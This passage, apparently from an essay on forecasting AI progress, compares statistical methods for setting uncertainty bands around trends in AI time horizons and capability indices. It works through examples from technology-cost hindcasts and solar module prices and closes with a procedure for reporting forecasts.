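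This problem applies to Epoch AI's interval for the next record-setting system on its capability index, because it uses the scatter of past systems around the fitted line. Hindcasts avoid the problem by measuring forecast errors directly.

### Faster progress and larger errors

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On the scale of natural logarithms, milk costs fell by 0.02 per year with shocks of 0.02, transistor costs by 0.50 with shocks of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs by 0.84 with shocks of 0.83. A straight line through all 53 technologies has an R² of 0.87:

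K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly improvement)

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggested that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may make fluctuations larger.

The AI time horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured grew by 1.22 per year on the same scale, faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. If the relationship holds at that rate, the yearly shocks would be about 1.4 doublings, or 0.8 under a curved version that Farmer and Lafond also fitted. With six years of data, the 95% interval for the next year's growth would be between ±1.8 and ±2.9 doublings. In the year to February 2026, time horizons grew about two doublings more than METR's long-run rate implied. An error of that size would not have been very surprising for a technology improving this quickly.

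The direction of the errors is harder to generalise. At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's forecasts predicted, but the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and few records are long enough to test it beyond that. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite when it compared forecasts made in various past years with 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Every method underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Statistical models captured the 2019 costs better than experts did, and the experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models.

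### Solar prices before and after 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar module prices from 1980 to 2013. Prices had fallen by about 10% per year, with shocks of 0.15 on the log scale. They expected this rate to continue but gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. With θ = 0, that chance would have been only 1.3%.

Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists yearly prices up to 2022. Its price for 2013 is lower than Farmer and Lafond's, so the fairest comparison is the change since 2013. By 2022, the price had fallen to 35% of its 2013 level. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a forecast of 41%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 154%. In every year from 2014 to 2022, the price was within 20% of the forecast.

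A trend fit would have done much worse. The next table compares three forecasts for 2022 that start from 2013, in 2021 dollars per watt. The trend fit uses Gapminder's prices from 1980 to 2013, and the random walks start from Gapminder's 2013 price.

| Method | Forecast | 95% interval | Price in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend fit, textbook prediction interval | $0.85 | $0.46 to $1.58 | $0.26, outside |
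| Random walk, θ = 0 | $0.30 | $0.11 to $0.81 | $0.26, inside |
| Random walk, θ = 0.63 | $0.30 | $0.08 to $1.13 | $0.26, inside |

The trend fit's interval missed the actual price in all nine years. The fit has an R² of 0.90, but its residuals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.70. In 2013, the fitted line was at $1.75 and the actual price was $0.73, so the forecast started $1.02 too high.

In 2008, even a forecast that started from the latest price would have missed the 2013 price. With Gapminder's prices from 1980 to 2008 and θ = 0.63, the 95% interval for 2013 runs from a 56% fall to a 10% rise. The price actually fell by 82%. Part of that fall may come from a change in the data, because Gapminder's source, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), switches in 2010 to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. But Farmer and Lafond's own price for 2013 implies a fall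 of about 77%, which is also far outside the interval.

The crash in prices roughly doubled the estimated size of the yearly shocks, so the 2013 forecast has a wide interval. Prices then fell more steadily, with shocks of only about 0.06 from 2014 to 2022, and the interval proved wider than necessary. The interval from just before the crash, the largest surprise in the record, had been much too narrow. The nine later hits come from a single forecast, so they count as roughly one test.

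More recent prices are inside the interval too. For 2025, Farmer and Lafond's method gives about $0.26 per watt in that year's dollars, with a 95% interval from about $0.05 to $1.30. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports European prices of $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. It also reports that Chinese companies often sold modules close to or below manufacturing cost because of overcapacity, so prices have probably fallen faster than manufacturing costs.

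### Using production instead of time

A forecaster might hope to narrow the interval by using a cause of progress instead of the date. Experience curves, also known as Wright's law, relate cost to the total number of units ever produced. Each doubling of this total is supposed to reduce the cost by a constant percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's data set. Their version works with yearly changes:

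change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

The coefficient ω is negative when costs fall as production accumulates. For solar modules it is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production reduces the price by about 23%.

Lafond and colleagues tested the experience curve using actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, the curve predicted costs only slightly better than extrapolating them over time, and mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to test. The two methods usually made similar errors in the same direction.

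This is because cumulative production tends to grow very smoothly, even when yearly production doesn't. If production grows by about 10% per year, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of yearly production. The total then grows at a nearly constant rate, so it adds little information beyond the date. For solar modules, the two methods forecast nearly identical rates of decline, with intervals of almost the same width.

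Lafond and colleagues also had to allow for shocks that carry over from one period to the next, and the correction estimated from past data alone was again too small. The correlation parameter averaged 0.19 across the individual records, while matching the distribution of forecast errors suggested about 0.4. At long horizons, these values widen the interval by factors of 1.17 and 1.30.

Their work also gives direct evidence of correlated residuals. When they fitted experience curves to cost levels instead of yearly changes, the Durbin-Watson statistic was lower than R² in about half the cases. This is a common warning sign of a spurious regression, like those Granger and Newbold produced from unrelated random walks.

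AI forecasts that use training compute instead of dates have a similar limit. They can show what would happen if compute growth slowed, as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast does. But if compute keeps growing steadily, using it in place of dates is unlikely to narrow the band much. A complete interval would also need to include uncertainty about future compute.

### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's results come from technologies that turned out to improve. They used each technology's full record to decide whether to include it, so their hindcasts leave out cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose by about 14% per year. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Lafond and colleagues warn of a similar bias in their own data, which come from examples that other researchers had chosen to publish. AI forecasters also tend to plot quantities that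 have already grown quickly. Past errors for successful technologies may therefore understate the risk that AI progress slows or stops.

The value of θ is harder to transfer, partly because many of the cost records are yearly averages. Suppose a cost follows a random walk through the year, with each change independent of the last. A shock in December barely affects that year's average but fully affects the next year's, so changes in the yearly averages are positively correlated. This alone produces a θ of about 0.27, almost exactly the average that Farmer and Lafond found in the individual records, and would widen a long-range interval by a factor of about 1.2. AI systems have individual release dates, so a forecast based on single releases doesn't need this part of the correction.

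Measurement error has the opposite effect. An overestimate makes one step too large and the next too small, so independent errors make neighbouring steps negatively correlated, which means a negative θ. Changes in quality can distort cost records, since a modern television is a very different product from an early one, but those records are still based on prices that buyers paid, whereas time horizons are estimates.

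Such errors could account for about two thirds of the variance of the steps between the seven time horizons examined earlier. If they did, and releases were evenly spaced, θ would be about −0.38, and a long-range interval should be about 0.6 times as wide as the simple random walk implies, rather than 1.4 times. Real shocks that carry over from one system to the next would raise θ, but seven points are too few to separate the two effects.

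## Which methods give a more trustworthy band?

With seven to 20 unevenly spaced AI systems, a forecaster can't reliably estimate both a trend and the correlation of the errors around it. The standard corrections for autocorrelation require estimating both, and they can make a band worse in short series. Methods do better when they add information from outside the series, such as METR's error bars, forecast errors for other technologies, or a stated judgement about how often trends break. However, the forecaster's assumptions then partly determine the band's width.

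### Correcting the regression

The Newey-West method keeps the fitted line and recalculates the slope's standard error. It first multiplies each residual by the distance of its date from the average date, so that uᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ. The squared standard error is then

[ Σ uᵢ² + 2 Σ wₖ Σ uᵢuᵢ₊ₖ ] / S², with wₖ = 1 − k/(m + 1)

where k runs from 1 to m. Errors more than m steps apart count as uncorrelated. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, give two simple rules for choosing m, n^(1/4) and 0.75n^(1/3). Both round down to 1 for a dozen points.

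With m = 1, products of neighbouring residuals get a weight of one half, and products of residuals further apart get none. The residuals are also smaller and less correlated than the true errors. For 12 evenly spaced points with ρ = 0.5, the squared standard error averages 29% of its true value, compared with 35% for the textbook formula. Multiplying by n/(n − 2), a common small-sample adjustment, only raises it to about the same level as the textbook formula's.

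Generalised least squares re-estimates the line as well. In the Prais-Winsten version, the forecaster fits a line and estimates the correlation r between neighbouring residuals. The forecaster then subtracts r times the previous observation from each observation, does the same to the dates and the constant, and refits the line. If the errors have first-order autocorrelation and r is right, the new errors are independent. For unevenly spaced dates, *Trend analysis of climate time series* (Mudelsee, 2019) replaces r with exp(−gap/T), where T is a persistence time estimated from the residuals. Two systems released five days apart then share nearly all of their error, and two released a year apart share much less.

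Bottomley and colleagues simulated 20 patterns of autocorrelation and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true size of a sudden step in a trend. These are the averages for series of 20 and 50 points:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Textbook regression | 84.3% |
| Newey-West | 74.3% |
| Prais-Winsten | 88.0% |
| Error model chosen by AIC | 80.8% |
| The true error model, with three correlation parameters | 65.2% |

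The true error model did worst because its three correlation parameters are hard to estimate well from short series. A more elaborate small-sample correction largely restored its coverage, but it did so by treating the data as much less informative. For 50 points with no autocorrelation, it cut the degrees of freedom from 47 to about nine.

Even Prais-Winsten stops helping when a series has fewer than 12 points. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* found in simulations that textbook regression had better coverage than every correction in such short series, even when autocorrelation was strong. Its coverage was still below 95%. Restricted maximum likelihood, the most accurate method for longer series, failed to produce an answer about 30% of the time. These studies fitted trends with three or four parameters, so a straight line, which has only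 two, should do slightly better with the same number of points.

A forecaster with only a dozen data points should therefore assume values of ρ instead of estimating one. Showing the bands for both ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, for example, lets readers see how much the band depends on that assumption. Any corrected regression accounts for scatter, uncertainty in the slope and unshared measurement error, but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong or the trend later breaks.

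### Resampling blocks and companies

The ordinary bootstrap fails for correlated data because drawing residuals one by one "destroys both the dependence structure and possible time variations in the variance" (*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane*, 2019). The moving-block bootstrap draws runs of neighbouring residuals instead. In Mudelsee's version, the forecaster fits a line, cuts the residuals into overlapping blocks, draws blocks at random until there are enough residuals, adds these to the fitted line and refits. The forecaster repeats the draw and refit 2,000 times and takes the spread of the resulting slopes as the standard error.

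Suppose there are 12 residuals, numbered in order of date, and each block contains three. There are ten possible blocks (1-2-3, 2-3-4 and so on), and each resample takes four. One resample might be

2-3-4, 9-10-11, 2-3-4, 6-7-8

The bootstrap loses the correlation between errors wherever two blocks join. At most four of the ten blocks can be chosen without overlap, so the bootstrap is based on about four separate pieces of evidence about how errors persist. Each block is also too short to contain a run of five systems below the line, like the one in Epoch AI's index.

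According to *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002), resampling in blocks of length ℓ keeps a share 1 − k/ℓ of the correlation between errors k steps apart. Blocks of three keep two thirds of it at one step, one third at two steps and none after that. For 12 points with ρ = 0.5, the slope's variance across resamples averages only about a third of the true variance, which is no better than the textbook formula. Longer blocks keep more of the correlation, but blocks of six leave only two draws per resample.

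Choosing the length from the data can make things worse. Mudelsee's formula is

ℓ = [√6 × r/(1 − r²)]^(2/3) × n^(1/3)

With 12 points and r = 0.5, the formula gives blocks of three. But the r calculated from 12 points is usually much lower, and at r = 0.15 the formula gives blocks of one, which is the ordinary bootstrap. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone trends, warns that the best block length is often hard to determine. It uses n^(1/4), which is about two for 12 points.

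*The stationary bootstrap* (1994) draws blocks of random length, so the joins don't fall at fixed positions. If each new residual has a one in three chance of starting a new block, the average length is three. *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance* (Nordman, 2009) showed that in large samples this method is as precise as using fixed blocks that don't overlap, although statisticians had long thought the randomness made it less precise than other block bootstraps. The stationary bootstrap still draws from the same dozen residuals. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) finds that the block bootstrap reaches its stated coverage only when the effective sample size is large.

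Uneven release dates also cause problems for the block bootstrap, which may take residuals from three systems released within a fortnight and place them on dates spread over a year. The autoregressive wild bootstrap avoids this by keeping each residual at its own date and multiplying it by a random number. The correlation between these random numbers fades as the gap between their dates grows. Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2018), in *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends*, show that the method needs no adjustment for missing observations. It suits irregular releases better than the block bootstrap does, but it can't recover correlation that the fitted line has already absorbed.

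Another option is to resample whole companies, or whole families of AI systems that share a base. Each resample then includes all of OpenAI's systems or none, which accounts for any tendency for their errors to be correlated. This method assumes that errors are independent between companies, which is doubtful when training methods spread between them within months. It may also miss the errors that matter most for the slope, since a company that is always half a doubling ahead of the trend hardly changes the slope if its releases span the whole period.

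The larger difficulty is the small number of companies. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns that standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few groups (here, companies). It recommends a modified bootstrap and suggests refitting the line without each group in turn to see whether the result depends heavily on one group. The usual multiplier for a 95% interval comes from a t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups: 2.8 for five companies, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two. The seven time horizons examined earlier come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

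For a dozen points, simulation is more practical than resampling. The forecaster generates artificial errors from a first-order process on the actual release dates, adds them to the fitted line and refits. Bühlmann finds that simulating from a fitted autoregression often outperforms resampling blocks when the autoregression's assumptions hold. Fitting the process to 12 residuals would bring back the bias in r, but a forecaster can simulate with an assumed ρ and repeat with other values.

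### Separating noise from lasting shocks

A random walk with drift allows shocks to last, and it can handle uneven dates if each step's variance is proportional to the time between releases. A dozen steps are too few to estimate θ, the share of each shock that carries over into the next step, so the forecaster has to borrow a value, such as the 0.63 pooled from other technologies. Another reason to borrow it, according to Lafond and colleagues, is that fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes forecasts worse.

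A state-space model also separates lasting shocks from measurement noise, which the random walk can't do. Let yᵢ be the measured log score of the i-th system, Lᵢ the true level of the frontier, bᵢ its growth rate and gᵢ the time since the previous release:

yᵢ = Lᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ has variance σᵢ²

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ + gᵢbᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ, where uᵢ has variance gᵢq

bᵢ = bᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ, where vᵢ has variance gᵢd

Measurement error e affects one observation, a shock u permanently moves the level, and a shock v changes the growth rate. The model reduces to a straight line with independent errors if q and d are zero, and to a random walk with drift if σ and d are zero. It can handle unevenly spaced dates because every variance depends on the gap between dates.

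After each release, the model moves its estimate of the level part of the way towards the new measurement. The fraction is V/(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the level before the measurement and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If the level and the measurement are each uncertain by 0.5 doublings, the estimate moves halfway. The forecast therefore starts between the trend and the latest point, and is closer to the trend when the measurement is less certain.

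For a measurement τ years ahead, the forecast variance is approximately

P + τ²R + τq + τ³d/3 + σ²

P and R are the variances of the current level and growth rate, and the formula treats their errors as independent. In an invented example, the level is uncertain by 0.32 doublings, the growth rate by 0.4 doublings per year, and each measurement by 0.5 doublings. A year's shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and in a year the growth rate typically changes by 0.5 doublings per year.

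| Source of variance | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Current growth rate | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Lasting shocks | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Changes in the growth rate | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| Measurement of the new system | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **95% half-width** | **±1.8 doublings** | **±4.3 doublings** |

Changes in the growth rate hardly matter to a forecast one year ahead, but they contribute almost half of the variance three years ahead. A dozen data points contain very little information about these changes.

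A dozen points are also too few to reliably separate measurement noise from shocks. In *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,400 series of 100 points from a simple state-space model and then tried to recover the true levels. In 29.6% of cases, the typical error was at least 50% larger than with the correct parameters. The problems were worst when measurement error exceeded the real shocks, which is when ecologists most need such models. In many fits, the estimated measurement error was near zero, so noise was mistaken for real movement.

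Giving the model the correct measurement error reduced the bad cases to 5.0%. Forecasters of time horizons can supply an estimate of this error, because METR's task bootstrap estimates it separately. They also need to know how errors are correlated across systems. They can estimate this with a bootstrap that draws the same tasks for every system in each repetition, but not from METR's horizon intervals alone, which are calculated separately for each system.

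The other two variances, q and d, still need assumptions or further data. According to *Population assessment using multivariate time‐series analysis*, it can be difficult to separate real fluctuations from observation error with a single series. A forecaster could fit time horizons and the ECI together, treating a shock to both as progress and a shock to only one as more likely to be noise. But the two measures rely partly on similar skills, so they may share some errors.

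### One model for tasks, AI systems and trend

A joint Bayesian model estimates the time horizons and their trend together, instead of in METR's two steps, so uncertainty in one part carries through to the others. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes three layers: a model of the observations, a model of the hidden process behind them, and prior distributions for the unknown parameters. For time horizons, they could be:

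1. The log-odds that system j completes task i are β × (Aⱼ − Dᵢ), where A is ability and D is difficulty.
2. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, with random variation for each task family and task. Ability follows a trend over time, plus a deviation for each system.
3. Prior distributions describe plausible values of the slope, the variances and the correlation between deviations.

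The deviations in the second layer can have any of the error structures above, including lasting shocks. Moss's model had this general structure. A fuller version would also estimate the human completion times.

The joint approach handles measurement error better than any other method here, but its results depend on how it models that error. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. In reply, a statistician who works with METR described a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. The two models probably disagree partly because the second separates tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times.

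Repeated attempts also contain less information than they appear to. Nguyen and Fithian allow a system's attempts at the same task to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, eight attempts give as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

Better measurement doesn't add AI systems to the data, so the trend still rests on 7 to 20 dates. In METR's tests on task families left out of the fit, the version that predicted best used one slope parameter for all AI systems instead of a separate one for each. Such tests can improve the model of tasks, but they can't show which trend will hold next year.

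### Future breaks and different curves

A forecaster can add trend breaks by simulation. Each simulated future starts from one of the bands above, with a stated chance of a break each year and a stated distribution for how much a break changes growth. For example, the forecaster might assume that the forecast error after three years would have a standard deviation of one doubling without breaks, and that breaks come once every five years on average and typically raise or lower growth by one doubling per year.

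In 55% of these simulated futures, no break occurs within three years. The central 50% band therefore widens by only about 30%, while the 95% band widens by about 80%, from ±2.0 to ±3.6 doublings. Multiplying every band by the same factor would not capture this difference. A state-space model with a drifting growth rate can produce the same variance, but its growth rate changes through many small movements.

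Past breaks are an unreliable guide to the rate and size of future ones. Mudelsee fitted a line with one bend to global temperatures starting in 1992. With data up to 2013, the bend fell in 1998 and warming was slower afterwards. Four more years of data moved the bend to 2013, with faster warming afterwards. The standard errors of the two dates were three and six years. Mudelsee advises researchers to choose the period they fit by objective criteria and to show how the results change with other choices. The same advice applies to AI forecasters who start their fits in 2019, 2023 or 2024.

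For the shape of the curve, the forecaster can average across several candidates. If shape k has weight wₖ, forecast fₖ and variance sₖ², the combined variance is

Σ wₖsₖ² + Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average forecast. Suppose two equally weighted curves predict 6 and 9 further doublings, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The combined standard deviation is 1.7, and disagreement between the curves supplies 78% of the variance.

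The weights can be based on how well each curve fits past data, for example by making them proportional to exp(−AIC/2). For Epoch AI's index, this gives 93% to the line with a bend and 7% to the straight line. Using BIC instead gives 85% and 15%. Both results favour the bend too strongly, because the calculations assume independent errors and don't fully allow for the search for the break date. When several curves fit equally well, as in Moss's analysis, the weights depend almost entirely on the forecaster's judgement. Averaging also leaves out any curve shape that wasn't among the candidates.

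### Using past forecast errors

A forecaster can also set a band's width at each distance from the spread of hindcast errors at that distance. The width then reflects all five sources of error, including trend breaks, to the extent that they affected the hindcasts.

AI series provide few such forecast errors. With 13 record-setting systems and at least five in each fit, there are only eight forecasts of the next system, and their errors are not independent because successive fits share data. There are even fewer forecasts two years ahead. Pooling errors across series worked for other technologies, but it helps less with AI metrics because the same breaks in trend affect many of them.

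Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to build an interval with guaranteed coverage. For a 90% interval, the forecaster collects n errors from forecasts of data that the fit didn't use and sorts them by size, smallest first. The error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, is the half-width of the interval. If the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the interval contains the next outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the fitted curve is wrong or the errors don't follow a bell-shaped distribution.

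The guarantee needs at least nine past errors for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With exactly nine, the half-width is the largest past error. The 90% coverage is an average over many possible sets of past errors, and one in ten sets of nine errors would give an interval with coverage below 77%.

*Code, Capital, and Clusters* (2026) uses yearly data from 2000 to 2024 to forecast the number of AI companies in the UK from 2025 to 2030, with 95% conformal intervals. If the first fit used five years of data, the 25 years would allow only 15 hindcasts six years ahead, fewer than the 19 required for the basic conformal guarantee at the 95% level.

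Errors in a trend are rarely exchangeable, because recent errors resemble each other and more distant forecasts have larger errors. Adaptive conformal methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a hit, so their long-run miss rate approaches the stated rate even if the trend changes. But with 90% intervals and a typical adjustment step of 0.05, the actual and stated miss rates are only guaranteed to be within 19/T of each other after T forecasts. Guaranteeing coverage within ten percentage points of 90% therefore takes 190 forecasts.

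Strong correlation also makes the coverage of a particular conformal interval harder to predict. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) finds that both the moving-block bootstrap and a Newey-West-type estimate substantially understate this uncertainty when errors have long memory.

| Method | Errors covered | With 7 to 20 uneven points |
|---|---|---|
| Newey-West | Scatter, slope | Usually too narrow |
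| Generalised least squares, estimated ρ | Scatter, slope | Estimated ρ is too low |
| Regression or simulation, assumed ρ | Scatter, slope | Usable, but ρ is a judgement |
| Block bootstraps | Scatter, slope | Too few blocks |
| Resampling companies | Scatter, slope | Too few companies |
| Random walk, pooled correlation | Scatter, slope, some past breaks | Usable, but counts noise as shocks |
| State-space model | Measurement, scatter, slope, gradual trend change | Usable with known measurement error and assumed drift |
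| Joint Bayesian model | Measurement, scatter, slope | Better on measurement than on trend |
| Break probabilities | Trend change | Depends on judgement |
| Averaging over curves | Wrong curve | Weights depend heavily on judgement |
| Hindcast errors | All five, as far as the past contains them | Too few beyond short range |
| Conformal prediction | Same as hindcast errors | At least 9 errors for 90%, 19 for 95% |

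The first five methods account for measurement error only where it appears as scatter in the data. For AI time horizons, the most promising combination is a state-space model that includes METR's measurement errors, a range of assumed drifts and an explicit probability of a break in the trend. Hindcasts can then test this model over short forecast periods.

### Scoring a band

Coverage alone is a poor way to choose between methods, because an interval from zero to infinity never misses. The interval score also penalises width. For an interval from l to u with a stated miss rate α, the score is

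(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

A lower score is better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 40 points. The score should use the logarithm of the quantity, or the largest values will dominate.

Forecasters get the best average score when their interval matches the true distribution. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the correct 95% interval averages 4.7, where lower is better. An interval half as wide averages 8.9, and one twice as wide averages 7.8, so the overcautious interval scores almost as badly as the overconfident one.

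The solar price forecasts for 2022 made from 2013 show how the score works. The trend fit's interval was 1.8 doublings wide and the price fell 0.8 doublings below it, which gave a score of about 35. The random walks scored 2.9 with θ = 0 and 3.8 with θ = 0.63. Both of their intervals contained the outcome, so the narrower one scored better, although thousands of hindcasts favoured the wider one. Comparing two reasonable widths therefore takes many outcomes, though a single one can reveal a bad miss.

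### Are wide bands any use?

The common objection that honest bands are too wide to guide a decision is sometimes correct. A planner can justify almost anything if the forecast for a time horizon runs from an hour to several years. When the method is at fault, as when a random walk treats measurement noise as real change, a better model can make the band narrower. But if the width comes from real uncertainty, a narrower band would conceal how uncertain the forecast is.

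Decisions also rarely require a narrow band, because they depend on the probability that something happens before preparations are ready. Suppose the central forecast puts a dangerous capability three years away, and preparing now costs a twentieth as much as the damage it would prevent if the capability arrived within a year. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival within a year is above 5%. If the forecast date has a standard deviation of six months, that chance is about 0.003%. If the standard deviation is 18 months, the chance is 9%. Preparing is therefore clearly worthwhile under the wider forecast, but not under the narrower one.

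Wide bands are less helpful for choices that need a specific date, such as when to finish a building. A planner facing such a choice can commit in stages and use forecasts for the next six or twelve months, which are narrower and easier to check.

### A procedure for reporting

1. **Set the data rules first.** State which AI systems count, where the series starts and which score it uses, then repeat the fit with at least one reasonable alternative for each choice.
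2. **Plot the residuals in order of date.** Look for long runs above or below the line and for bends. Report the lag-1 autocorrelation with the value that independent errors would give on the same dates. Don't rely on a Durbin-Watson test, which never detected autocorrelation with fewer than 12 points in the simulations of *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*.
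3. **Report several error models.** Include independent errors, errors that fade with an assumed ρ, and lasting shocks with measurement noise removed. If the resulting bands differ greatly, show all of them and explain which one the forecast uses.
4. **State a prediction interval.** Give the date, the quantity and the probability, and say whether the interval is for the true level or the next measured score. A 50% interval next to the 90% one shows how much of the width comes from unlikely outcomes.
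5. **List what the interval leaves out.** Go through measurement, scatter, slope, curve and trend breaks. If the interval omits breaks, it is a forecast that assumes there will be none.
6. **Register the forecast for scoring.** Publish it with a date, the data source that will settle it and the scoring rule. Say in advance what happens if the source changes its tasks, as METR did in January and November 2026. Keep later revisions as separate forecasts, and score the original even if it already looks wrong.
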